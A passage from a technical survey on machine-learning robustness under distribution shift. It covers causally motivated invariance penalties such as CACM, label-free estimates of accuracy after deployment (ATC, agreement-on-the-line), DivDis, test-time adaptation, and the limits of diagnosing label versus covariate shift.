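Kaur and colleagues built this reasoning into a method called CACM (Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization). The user states how each recorded attribute relates to the label, or supplies a full causal graph. CACM derives the constraints and adds a matching penalty to the ERM loss. For an attribute caused by the label, the penalty is

Σ MMD( P(φ(X) | a_i, y), P(φ(X) | a_j, y) ),

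summed over environments, classes y and pairs of attribute values. MMD here stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they match. With cats and dogs, the penalty compares indoor cats with outdoor cats and indoor dogs with outdoor dogs.

They tested CACM against 15 other methods on three sets of images. The digits have two classes, and 25% of the labels are wrong, so the best achievable accuracy is 75%. Colour matches the label for 90% and 80% of digits in the two training environments but 10% in the test environment. The digits are rotated by 15° and 60° in training and by 90° in the test. Small NORB shows five kinds of toy. Its lighting is linked to the kind of toy, and its viewing angle varies independently. In the altered Waterbirds, half the training images are darkened and every test image has rain. The table gives worst-group accuracy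 for Waterbirds and ordinary accuracy elsewhere, in percent.

| Test | ERM | IRM | MMD | C-MMD | Best of the 15 | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour | 30.9 | 50.0 | 29.7 | 29.4 | 50.0 (IRM) | 70.4 |
| Digits, rotation | 61.9 | 61.2 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.5 (CORAL) | 62.4 |
| Digits, both | 25.2 | 39.6 | 24.1 | 32.2 | 49.3 (IB-IRM) | 54.1 |
| Small NORB, lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 66.7 (IRM) | 85.4 |
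| Small NORB, angle | 78.6 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 80.4 (Mixup) | 80.5 |
| Small NORB, both | 64.0 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 64.2 (MLDG) | 69.6 |
| Waterbirds | 66.0 | 61.2 | 68.1 | 77.0 | 78.5 (DANN) | 84.5 |
| Waterbirds with weather | 37.0 | 37.7 | 45.2 | 52.3 | 64.7 (Mixup) | 70.5 |

CACM had large leads on colour and lighting, where it was given the colour or lighting of every training image and the other methods were given only the environment. Its 20-point lead over IRM on coloured digits may therefore reflect the extra labels as well as the choice of constraint. On rotation and viewing angle, where all methods had the same information, CACM had no clear lead.

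The original Waterbirds test is fairer because the other methods also received the backgrounds, and CACM still beat the next best method by six points. However, GroupDRO scored only 70.4% in that test but 84.8% on Waterbirds in the comparison by Bell and colleagues, about the same as CACM. Kaur and colleagues also tuned every method on validation data that followed the test distribution.

### The cost of a wrong constraint

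The small NORB lighting test isolates the effect of the constraint, because Kaur and colleagues gave the same method different constraints on the same attribute:

| Constraint on lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Independent of the representation | 72.7% |
| Independent within each environment | 76.2% |
| Independent within each class | 79.7% |
| Independent within each class and environment (correct) | 85.4% |

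The correct constraint is clearly best, but even the worst of the others beats ERM by seven points, so recording the attribute was useful here even when the theory about it was wrong. The strength of the penalty is the bigger danger. When Kaur and colleagues increased it, accuracy fell below 40% with the within-environment constraint but hardly changed with the correct one. A developer without target data would struggle to find a safe penalty strength for a wrong constraint.

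Conditioning on the environment matters on small NORB because each environment contains different toys, so X_c differs between environments. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) had shown that the unconditional and class-conditional constraints both fail in this situation. On the coloured digits, where every environment draws from the same pool, conditioning on the environment as well as the class raised accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%.

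With two attributes, a mistake about their roles can remove most of the benefit. When Kaur and colleagues swapped the roles of lighting and viewing angle, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1%, about one percentage point above ERM.

### Inferring the relation from data

Kaur and colleagues also give tests for finding an attribute's relation to the label:

1. If A ⊥ Y, the attribute is independent of the label.
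2. Otherwise, if Y ⊥ E | A, selection links them.
3. Otherwise, if X ⊥ E | A, Y, the label causes the attribute.
4. Otherwise, they are confounded.

The second test works because a background caused by the animal is a common effect of the animal and the environment. An outdoor photograph from a website that mostly publishes indoor ones is more likely to show a dog, so the environment still helps to predict the label once the background is known. Under selection, the environment adds no information about the label once the background is known. The third test compares images with the same animal and background across environments. They should look alike if the animal caused the background, but not if the two share a hidden cause.

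These tests work only if the dataset records every attribute, all the attributes correlated with the label have the same relation to it, and the environment is not correlated with the causal features. The last condition fails if, for example, one hospital treats sicker patients than another. The environment then carries direct information about both the input and the label, so the second and third tests fail whatever the true relation is, and the procedure always returns "confounded".

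Small NORB does not meet this condition. A developer who followed the tests on this dataset would classify lighting as confounded and require independence within each environment, which gave 76.2% accuracy instead of 85.4%.

So the developer generally has to supply the relation. Kaur and colleagues argue that this is easier than drawing a full graph, but the judgement can still be subtle. In the satellite dataset FMoW, some regions are over-represented for certain types of land use because images of them were easier to collect. Kaur and colleagues call this confounding, although it resembles selection, reasoning that nobody chose the images by their labels. This classification determines whether the penalty should compare regions within each class or across all classes.

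### Whether the label causes the input

The direction of causation between input and label matters too. Veitch and colleagues call prediction causal if the input causes the label, as when a review's text leads readers to mark it as helpful. It is anti-causal if the label causes the input, as when a reviewer's star rating shapes the text. They want predictions that would stay the same if only the nuisance attribute had been different. Such a model must satisfy the following:

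| Direction | Link between attribute and label | Required independence |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Any | Prediction ⊥ A given Y |
| Causal | Confounding, no selection | Prediction ⊥ A |
| Causal | Selection, no confounding | Prediction ⊥ A given Y |

The third row also assumes that the attribute is purely spurious, meaning that the part of the input the attribute does not affect would otherwise be enough to predict the label.

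Kaur and colleagues derive an anti-causal version of their graph in which one constraint, independence within each class and environment, is valid for all four relations. This limits the impossibility result, because a developer who is sure that the label causes the input doesn't need to know how the attribute arose. But the causal direction is not always obvious. The animal in a photograph causes the image, but an annotator produces the recorded label by looking at that image.

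Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon clothing reviews with BERT, a pretrained language model. For the anti-causal task, predicting a product's category, the class-conditional penalty made predictions less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, while the unconditional penalty made them more sensitive than they were with no penalty. For the causal task, predicting helpfulness, the unconditional penalty gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and helpfulness changed. Without a penalty, accuracy fell below chance when the link reversed.

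Veitch and colleagues found the same on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "not" are linked to the label "contradiction". Annotators wrote the sentences to fit a given label, so the task is anti-causal. The class-conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, and the unconditional one did not. This is good evidence for the theory, because the theory predicted in advance which penalty would help on real text. But they created or adjusted the spurious link in the review data, and they knew which attribute to penalize.

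The direction also affects other families of methods. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that balancing a dataset often fails to remove only the unwanted dependences in its causal graph, and can even interfere with an added penalty. Data augmentation depends less on the graph. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) proves that ideal augmentation, combined with a requirement that the representation stay the same under it, works for all the causal structures the paper considers. Ideal augmentation would produce every variation of the nuisance factors without altering anything relevant to the label. Real augmentation falls short of this; for example, recolouring a bird in an image may make it look like another species.

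### Choosing the structure automatically

Wang and Veitch also cover datasets that record environments but not attributes. They identify three possible causal structures, and the right constraint for each corresponds to one of the three families of methods. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose to choose among them during training. Their method, SaCRL, measures how badly the current representation violates each constraint, V_k, and gives that constraint the weight

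α_k = exp(−βV_k) / Σ_j exp(−βV_j).

The least violated constraint gets the most weight, and β grows during training so the choice becomes firmer. The idea is that a model can satisfy the correct constraint without losing predictive information, but would lose some by satisfying a wrong one.

On synthetic data with 5,000 examples, SaCRL found the correct structure at least 95% of the time. With 500 examples, it identified the anti-causal structure in only 68% of runs. On five benchmarks built from published causal networks, it found the correct structure in 75% to 95% of runs.

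On coloured digits, SaCRL chose the correct constraint in 92% of runs, but its accuracy was only 45.2%, against 27.2% for ERM. CIRCE, which always uses the correct constraint, scored 10.3%, about what a model would get by relying on colour alone. So identifying the right constraint is not enough if training fails to enforce it.

The PACS results raise a different doubt. SaCRL chose the anti-causal structure when the test domain was paintings or sketches, and a different one when it was photographs or cartoons. Any two of these training sets share two of their three domains, and it is hard to see why the causal relation between an animal and its label should depend on which styles are present. Behnam and Wang report that none of the three constraints holds exactly on PACS, and describe each choice only as the closest fit.

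With a fixed pretrained network, SaCRL still beat ERM by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.4 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome. But Behnam and Wang chose the penalty strength using accuracy on the test domain. When they trained the whole network and tested on the photographs in PACS, SaCRL no longer beat ERM (95.0% versus 95.1%).

### Causal features in real tables

The causal approach assumes that causal relations are stable and that other relations may not be. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested a simple version of this approach on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and politics. They used published research to pick features that almost certainly cause the target. When the target was diabetes, they classified education and former smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect.

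In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, on both familiar and new domains. IRM and VREx did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features. These results challenge the assumption behind both dropping non-causal features and CACM, but they do not test CACM itself, which penalizes dependence on an attribute instead of removing features.

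Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many features labelled causal were among the least stable. In the income task, the relation of birthplace and race to income changed considerably between domains, while many non-causal features hardly shifted. Their simulation shows that a model restricted to the causal feature performs better when the non-causal relations reverse. This defends the theory but helps developers little, because careful use of the research literature had not identified the stable features.

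In *When Shift Happens* (2025), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues attribute the result to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between domains. Extra features then help by partly substituting for the missing variable. In experiments they reported at a 2026 conference, using all features instead of only causal ones raised accuracy on new domains from 69.9% to 77.0% for XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, and from 61.2% to 64.9% for IRM. They prove that under such shifts a good model must learn relations specific to each environment, which an invariance penalty discourages.

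### What a correct graph leaves open

Even with the right graph, the constraints are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a model gives half of the indoor cats a score of 0.6 and the other half 0.8, and would swap the two scores if the same cats were outdoors. The distribution of scores is the same in both settings, so the class-conditional penalty is zero, but every prediction depends on the background. The penalty also cannot remove the influence of an attribute that nobody recorded.

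The graph may be wrong, and *Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that unobserved confounders make such assumptions hard to verify. Algorithms that infer graphs from data are not yet a reliable substitute. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 3,450 synthetic tables without distribution shift. The study considered each target's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects, which together make all other features redundant.

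Restricting a model to the true set of features reduced its typical error by 2% to 35%, depending on the model. The sets that the three algorithms recovered rarely did better than using all features, and none of the algorithms could handle tables with many more than 200 features. Leaving out a relevant feature was also worse than including a redundant one, so an algorithm that keeps a feature only when the evidence for it is strong may do more harm than good.

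Language models are another possible source of graphs. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to infer causal graphs from statistics do well on familiar problems but fail when only the variable names change. They also get much worse as the number of variables grows. The paper proposes asking the language model only simple questions, such as whether changing one variable would change another, and leaving the choice of graph to a separate statistical procedure.

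CACM needs a similarly simple judgement, such as whether the kind of animal influences where people photograph it. A language model might make that judgement from general knowledge. The renaming result does not show whether it would do so well, because the judgement depends on knowing what the variables are.

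## Waiting for deployment data before choosing

A developer can also train several candidates and wait for target data before picking or adapting one. The developer can then base the decision on the shift that has occurred rather than on a forecast. Target data usually arrive without labels, because labelling takes time and expertise, so much depends on what the developer can learn from the inputs alone.

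### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier gives a probability for each answer, and the average of its highest probabilities is a crude estimate of its accuracy. This estimate is often too high after a shift, because the model remains confident while making more mistakes. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC) instead:

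1. Measure the model's confidence on held-out familiar data, for which the error rate is known.
2. Set a threshold so that the share of familiar examples below it equals that error rate.
3. Count the share of target examples below the same threshold. This is the estimated error on target data.

Suppose a model gets two of ten familiar images wrong, and its confidences are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.70 leaves two images below it, which matches the number of errors. These need not be the two images the model got wrong, since only the counts have to match. If four of ten target images have a confidence below 0.70, the estimated error is 40%.

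The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet categories into broad classes. "New subgroups" means the target images show kinds of animal or object that were absent from training.

| Target data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| FMoW satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
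| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| CivilComments | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Living-17, same subgroups | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC is clearly better than average confidence, but it can be badly wrong when the target data contain new subgroups. Garg and colleagues prove that no estimate of this kind can work for every shift.

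They also analyse a simple case with one reliable feature and one spurious feature, such as a model that tells cats from dogs using both the animal and the background. All its errors and all its answers with confidence below the threshold come from images where the two features conflict, such as cats outdoors. If these images become more common, errors and low-confidence answers increase in proportion, so ATC's estimate stays accurate.

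This result holds only if the model gives some weight to the reliable feature. A model that used only the background would be as confident about outdoor cats as about indoor ones, so ATC would still estimate 90% accuracy after the true accuracy had fallen to 50%. ATC can also overestimate accuracy if the target data contain fewer clear-cut examples of each class.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

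If two models give different answers for the same image, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement is therefore a sign of error that a developer can measure without labels. But the disagreement rate is a poor direct estimate of the error rate, because models often make the same mistakes.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a better way to use unlabeled deployment data. When the accuracies of many neural networks follow accuracy on the line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree follow nearly the same line. On FMoW, for example, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate target accuracy from accuracy on familiar data.

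Suppose one pair of models agrees on 92% of familiar images and 82% of target images, and another pair on 84% and 72%. After the probit transform, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.81 and an offset of about −0.22. A model that is 90% accurate on familiar images should then be about 79% accurate on target images.

A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreement with the others. Let v be a model's familiar accuracy and u its unknown target accuracy, both after the probit transform, and let a be the fitted slope. Each pair of models i and j gives one equation:

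(u_i + u_j)/2 = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a · [ (v_i + v_j)/2 − Φ⁻¹(familiar agreement) ].

Three models give enough equations to solve for every u. The table compares the average errors of three estimates, again in percentage points.

| Target data | ALine-D | ATC | Disagreement rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
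| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| iWildCam | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

ALine-D does worst on iWildCam and Camelyon17, where neither accuracy nor agreement follows a clear line. Its advantage over ATC is that a developer can detect this problem in advance, because checking how well the agreement rates fit a line requires no labels. The matching slopes seem to be specific to neural networks. For other models, such as random forests, agreement may follow a line, but not the same line as accuracy.

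The developer can use snapshots from a single training run instead of a large collection of networks. Such snapshots gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 (another new test set for CIFAR-10) and 3.6 points on ImageNet-V2.

Agreement on the line is more useful for estimating a model's accuracy than for choosing between models. The simple version applies the same rising line to every model's accuracy on familiar data, so it always keeps the models in their original order. If the line fits well, the developer could have chosen the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data without waiting for deployment data. Waiting could be more useful when the line fits poorly, but the estimates are then less reliable.

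### Ranking the candidates

Accurate estimates don't guarantee a correct ranking. A method whose accuracy estimates are off by at most two points can still reverse the order of two models that are three points apart. A method can also make large errors and rank the models correctly, for example if it overestimates every model's accuracy by ten points.

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, tested 12 unlabelled criteria on both tasks. Some criteria measure how confident a model is, and others measure how evenly its answers are spread over the classes. The most reliable one, the nuclear norm, combines the two. It puts the predicted probabilities in a matrix P, with a row for each of n images and a column for each of k classes, and computes

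score = (sum of the singular values of P) / √(n · min(n, k)).

With four images and two classes, a model scores 1 if it labels two images as cats and two as dogs, each with 100% probability. It scores 0.71 if it labels all four as cats with 100% probability, and 0.5 if it gives every image a 50% chance of being a cat.

The nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.98 for estimating one model's accuracy across the corrupted test sets of ImageNet-C, compared with 0.86 for ATC. The next table shows how well four criteria ranked different models on the same test set. A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking was correct, and 0 means it was unrelated to the correct order.

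| Test set | Average confidence | ATC | Evenness of predicted classes | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.709 | 0.994 | 0.483 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 with severe noise | 0.049 | 0.220 | 0.810 | 0.939 |
| DomainNet | 0.598 | 0.706 | 0.632 | 0.919 |
| iWildCam | 0.912 | 0.835 | −0.415 | 0.876 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.192 | 0.111 | 0.581 | 0.772 |

ATC ranks models almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2, but accuracy on familiar data already ranks them very well there. On Camelyon17, where models with similar accuracy on familiar data can differ greatly after the shift, ATC is almost useless. The nuclear norm does much better, though its correlation of 0.77 does not guarantee that the top-ranked model is the best one.

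The nuclear norm is also higher when predictions are spread evenly across classes, which is a disadvantage if the true classes are uneven. If nine of ten target images show cats and one shows a dog, a model that is certain and always right scores 0.89, while an equally certain model that labels five of the images "dog" scores 1. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one.

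All criteria of this type can fail when a spurious correlation breaks. Suppose the target set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, with half of each indoors and half outdoors. One model classifies the images by animal and another by background, both with full confidence in every prediction. Each labels half of the images "cat", so their confidence, evenness and nuclear norm are identical, even though the first model is 100% accurate and the second is 50% accurate.

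These results are only indirect evidence about choosing a robustness method, because Deng and colleagues ranked trained models that differed mainly in architecture and training. Choosing among test-time adaptation runs may be harder still. Many adaptation methods directly minimize entropy, a measure of how uncertain the predictions are, so low entropy is then weak evidence of accuracy.

Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, show how severe this can be. They ran DeYO, an adaptation method, five times on blurred ImageNet images, changing only the random seed:

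| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 2 | 0.244 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 4 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 5 | 0.249 | 32.9% |

Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would give 34.6% accuracy, below the average of 38.4% and more than ten points below the best run. In the CLIP adaptation study, results were similarly sensitive to the learning rate, which a developer would also have to set without labels.

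### Training candidates to disagree

If unlabelled data cannot identify the right candidate, they can still show which examples the candidates disagree on. Labelling a few of those examples may then be enough to choose between the candidates. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces a method based on this idea, called DivDis.

DivDis trains one network with several output layers, or heads, which share the same internal features. Every head must fit the labelled training data. On unlabelled target data, a penalty pushes the heads towards predictions that are statistically independent of each other. The full training loss is

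Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i R(f_i),

where L is the usual loss on the training data and I is the mutual information between two heads' target predictions, which is zero when they are independent. R keeps each head's mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix, so that no head labels everything "cat".

Lee and colleagues train the heads to make independent predictions because rewarding disagreement alone could produce a head that always gives the opposite answer to another, and so relies on the same feature. With independent predictions, one head can learn to recognize the animal and another the background.

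After training, the developer labels the target images on which the heads differ most and keeps the head that gets the most right. If the training set contained only indoor cats and outdoor dogs, both heads could fit it perfectly. One labelled photograph of a cat outdoors would show which head to keep.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds after removing every bird on an unusual background. DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, while an ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8%. Using target labels to choose the better model from that ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%. The labels helped only when the candidates included a model that had learned the right feature. On fully correlated data, DivDis with four target labels also beat two methods that used 128 labelled target images for training.

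On the original Camelyon17 task, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled target data. On CelebA, however, its worst-group accuracy was only 55.0%, barely better than guessing between two classes. JTT, which gives extra weight to training examples that an earlier model got wrong, reached 81.1% when its developers tuned it with group labels but only 40.6% without those labels.

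How well DivDis works depends on the target data. If animals and backgrounds remain strongly linked in deployment, the correct predictions for the two are not independent, and the penalty may push a head away from the right answer. With only two heads, the method may also miss the feature that matters, in which case more labels cannot fix the problem.

### How many labels are enough

When two models disagree about a cat-or-dog image, exactly one of them is right, so each label counts in favour of one model. Suppose the better model is right in 90% of the disagreements. Then the label for one randomly chosen disagreement identifies the better model 90% of the time, and a majority vote over five identifies it 99% of the time.

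Models of similar quality are harder to tell apart. Suppose one is 85% accurate and the other 80%, and they disagree on 15% of images. The better model is right in two thirds of the disagreements. Labelling five of these disagreements identifies the better model 79% of the time, and labelling 15 identifies it 91% of the time. A developer who labelled target images at random would need about 100 of them to find 15 disagreements.

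A small labelling budget is therefore most useful for avoiding a serious mistake, such as choosing a model that relies on backgrounds. It is less useful for choosing between two reasonable methods, but a wrong choice there does less harm. These figures depend on the labels being correct and the labelled images being typical of the disagreements. Choosing only the images with the largest differences, as DivDis does, could favour a model that happens to do well on extreme cases.

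### Averaging several adapted models

Shamsi and colleagues also keep several hypotheses, but they average the predictions instead of choosing one hypothesis. Their method makes several copies of a network's normalization layers and adapts each copy to the unlabelled target data. A penalty encourages the copies to differ, for example by discouraging them from responding in the same way to small changes in the input.

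They tested it on corrupted ImageNet images that arrived one at a time. A vision transformer's accuracy was 29.9% without adaptation and 60.6% with one copy adapted by DeYO. Averaging several independently adapted copies raised accuracy to 62.2%, and adding a penalty raised it to as much as 63.4%. Most of the improvement came from adapting a single copy, and more than half of the rest came from ordinary averaging.

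Averaging gave little protection when every copy failed. In a stream of foggy images with changing class frequencies, a convolutional network had 33.6% accuracy without adaptation. Adapting the network with DeYO reduced this to 1.0%, and averaging independent copies gave 1.4%. The most successful penalty raised accuracy to 15.8%, less than half that of the unadapted model, which should therefore remain among the candidates.

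### Choosing a prognostic model for a hospital

In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) delay the choice of a medical prediction model until deployment data are available. They study patients at six hospitals who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. A hospital that wants to predict whether the cancer will return within five years usually has to choose among several models developed elsewhere.

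One proposed rule is to choose the model from the hospital whose average five-year outcome is closest to one's own hospital's. The measure of error was calibration error, the average gap between the predicted risk and the observed frequency. Among patients treated with surgery alone, who came from five of the hospitals, the chosen model always had the lowest or second-lowest error. Calibration error tended to rise with the difference in average outcomes between hospitals, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for these patients and 0.74 for patients who also had chemotherapy.

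At Johns Hopkins, 22% of the patients treated with surgery alone were alive without recurrence after five years, compared with 25% in Rotterdam and 62% in Graz. The Johns Hopkins model had a calibration error below 0.10 in Rotterdam but nearly 0.35 in Graz.

Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. A model that predicts an average recurrence risk of 78% for patients whose actual rate is 38% must have a calibration error of at least 0.40. A hospital that knows its average outcome could also use it to recalibrate an existing model, although Bertsimas and colleagues intend their rule for cases where that is not feasible.

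Good calibration did not always make a model useful. The Graz model was well calibrated for surgery-only patients at the Cleveland Clinic, but it gave nearly all of them a risk between 20% and 45%. Using it to decide who should have chemotherapy was hardly better than treating everyone.

Besides unlabelled data, the rule also requires the patients' average outcome after five years, though the hospital does not need labels for individual patients when choosing. Older records can supply this average if patients and treatments have not changed much since.

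Bertsimas and colleagues also reweighted the training patients to match the average outcomes in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. This improved average calibration at other hospitals for seven of the ten training groups. It needs no data from the target hospital, so a developer can do it before deployment and still choose a model for a particular hospital later.

### The cost of waiting

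While the developer waits, some system has to run on the new distribution. If it is one of the candidates, the developer has already made a first choice without target data, and its mistakes harm people until the developer can make a better one. Alarms for rising error can shorten this period, but they don't show which candidate should replace the current one.

Even estimates from unlabelled data take time. If the true share of target images below ATC's threshold is 20%, estimating it with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,600 independent images. An online photo service may collect that many in seconds, but a small clinic may need months. DivDis adds a delay because its heads must train on the target data before anyone can choose between them.

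A photo service may be able to accept a few thousand wrongly sorted pictures while it gathers data to choose a better method, but a car that enters fog for the first time has to recognize pedestrians immediately. Where the existing procedure can continue, such as doctors reading scans themselves, a developer can run the candidates in the background and compare them before any affects a decision. This avoids harm from a bad first choice but delays any benefit from the model.

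Waiting works best if the shift lasts. If conditions change again before enough data arrive, the developer will choose a model for a distribution that no longer exists.

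## Whether the type of shift can be diagnosed

Many reasons for choosing one robustness method over another depend on the type of shift. A correction for class frequency, for instance, helps under label shift but can do harm under covariate shift. Developers who could diagnose the type would often have good reason to depart from a single default method. How well they can diagnose it depends on whether they have unlabelled target data, labelled target data or only training data.

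### One set of inputs, two explanations

Suppose a clinic trains a model to predict kidney disease (Y = 1) from one feature, high blood pressure (X = 1). Half of its patients have the disease. High blood pressure occurs in 90% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without it, or 60% of all patients. A second clinic then starts using the model, and 84% of its patients have high blood pressure. The numbers are invented, but high blood pressure can in fact be both a cause and a consequence of kidney disease, so the higher rate at the second clinic has two plausible explanations.

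Under label shift, the disease is more common at the second clinic and affects blood pressure as before. If π is the share of its patients with the disease, then 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.84, so π = 0.9. Under covariate shift, more patients have high blood pressure for some other reason, such as age, but the risk of disease at a given blood pressure is unchanged.

The simple rule predicts disease only for patients with high blood pressure. Correcting it for the new class frequencies makes it predict disease for everyone.

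| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 90% | 65% |
| Risk with high blood pressure | 96% | 75% |
| Risk with normal blood pressure | 56% | 12.5% |
| Accuracy of the simple rule | 88% | 77% |
| Accuracy of the corrected rule | 90% | 65% |

The correction gains two points in one case and loses twelve in the other. The second clinic's blood pressure readings fit both cases equally well, and more readings would not help tell them apart.

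Either assumption alone would let the developer estimate accuracy from the first clinic's labelled patients. Under covariate shift, the developer gives patients with high blood pressure a weight of 0.84/0.6 = 1.4 and the others 0.16/0.4 = 0.4, which gives an estimate of 77% for the simple rule. Under label shift, patients with the disease get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the others 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which gives an estimate of 88%.

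Garg and colleagues proved in general that, even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and the target inputs, nobody can determine the target accuracy of every classifier unless assumptions about the shift leave only one possible P(Y|X). Suppose two versions of P(Y|X) are possible, and a classifier predicts 0 where label 1 is more likely under the first version than under the second, and 1 where label 1 is less likely. The classifier has a higher error under the first version, but nobody can tell from the data which version is true. ATC and similar methods therefore cannot work for every type of shift.

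The paper's own example uses two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, whose proportions change. Its claim that covariate shift and label shift then give every classifier different errors is slightly too strong. In the clinic example, predicting disease for everyone is more accurate under label shift, while predicting it for nobody is more accurate under covariate shift (35% against 10%). With a continuous measurement, some cut-off between these extremes would be equally accurate under both. But the theorem requires only one classifier whose errors differ between the two shifts.

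### What the inputs can rule out

Unlabelled data can still provide evidence about the type. Under pure label shift, the target inputs must be a mixture of inputs from the old classes. If 95% of the second clinic's patients had high blood pressure, label shift alone could not explain it, because mixing classes with rates of 90% and 30% cannot give a rate above 90%. Label shift alone also could not explain foggy images if all the old ones were clear. Covariate shift does not restrict the inputs in this way, so unlabelled data cannot rule it out.

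With one yes-or-no feature, a match with label shift is weak evidence for it, since any share between 30% and 90% fits. A match is stronger evidence with thousands of features, because a covariate shift would rarely produce an exact mixture of the old classes by chance. The theorem rules out certainty without further assumptions, but a developer may still have good reason to think one type of shift is more likely.

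Unlabelled data can also show how the inputs changed. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that the usual practice with tabular data is just to compare averages. The paper instead fits a map that moves each training input to a corresponding point in the target distribution, so an operator can see which features or groups shifted. Such a map could show that blood pressure rose mainly among older patients. The operator would still need medical knowledge to judge whether the risk at a given blood pressure had changed.

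### When knowing the type is not enough

Even a developer who knows that P(Y|X) has not changed (covariate shift) may be unable to choose a good method. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied covariate shift alongside the assumptions that training and target inputs have similar distributions and that some available classifier has low error on both. If either assumption is dropped, covariate shift and the other assumption do not guarantee success for any algorithm that lacks target labels.

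For example, if a training set contains only indoor cats and outdoor dogs, we can't tell whether a classifier should rely on the animal or the background just from knowing that P(Y|X) will not change.

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the training examples so that they resemble the target inputs. Ben David and colleagues found pairs of tasks that cannot be told apart without target labels, even though reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly harms it in the other. Knowing the type of shift is therefore not always enough to choose a method.

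Ben-David and Urner's later paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, is more encouraging about unlabelled data. It shows that in some settings most of the examples required can be unlabelled target data, which are usually much cheaper than labelled data. However, even under very strong assumptions, the total number required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

### Inferring the hidden change from the visible one

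P(Y|X) may tend to change more when P(X) changes more. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) investigates whether covariate shift can predict changes in P(Y|X). *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) describes that paper's result as an empirical bound on how much P(Y|X) could have changed given the observed covariate shift, based on 680 replication studies. The bound relies on a standardized measure of shift.

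Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, offer a model that would explain such a pattern. In its simplest form, many small local influences make some combinations of inputs and outcomes slightly more common and others slightly rarer, with no preferred direction. For any quantity with standard deviation σ, the difference between its averages at two sites then has variance

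σ² · (1/n_s + 1/n_t + δ²),

where n_s and n_t are the sample sizes and δ measures the strength of the random shift. Because δ is the same for inputs and outcomes, a researcher can estimate it from the inputs alone.

For example, suppose a study samples 1,000 patients from each of two hospitals, and the squared differences between their average inputs, measured in standard deviations, average 0.012. Sampling error accounts for 0.002 of this, so δ² is 0.010. The average outcome should then typically differ between the hospitals by about 0.1 standard deviations.

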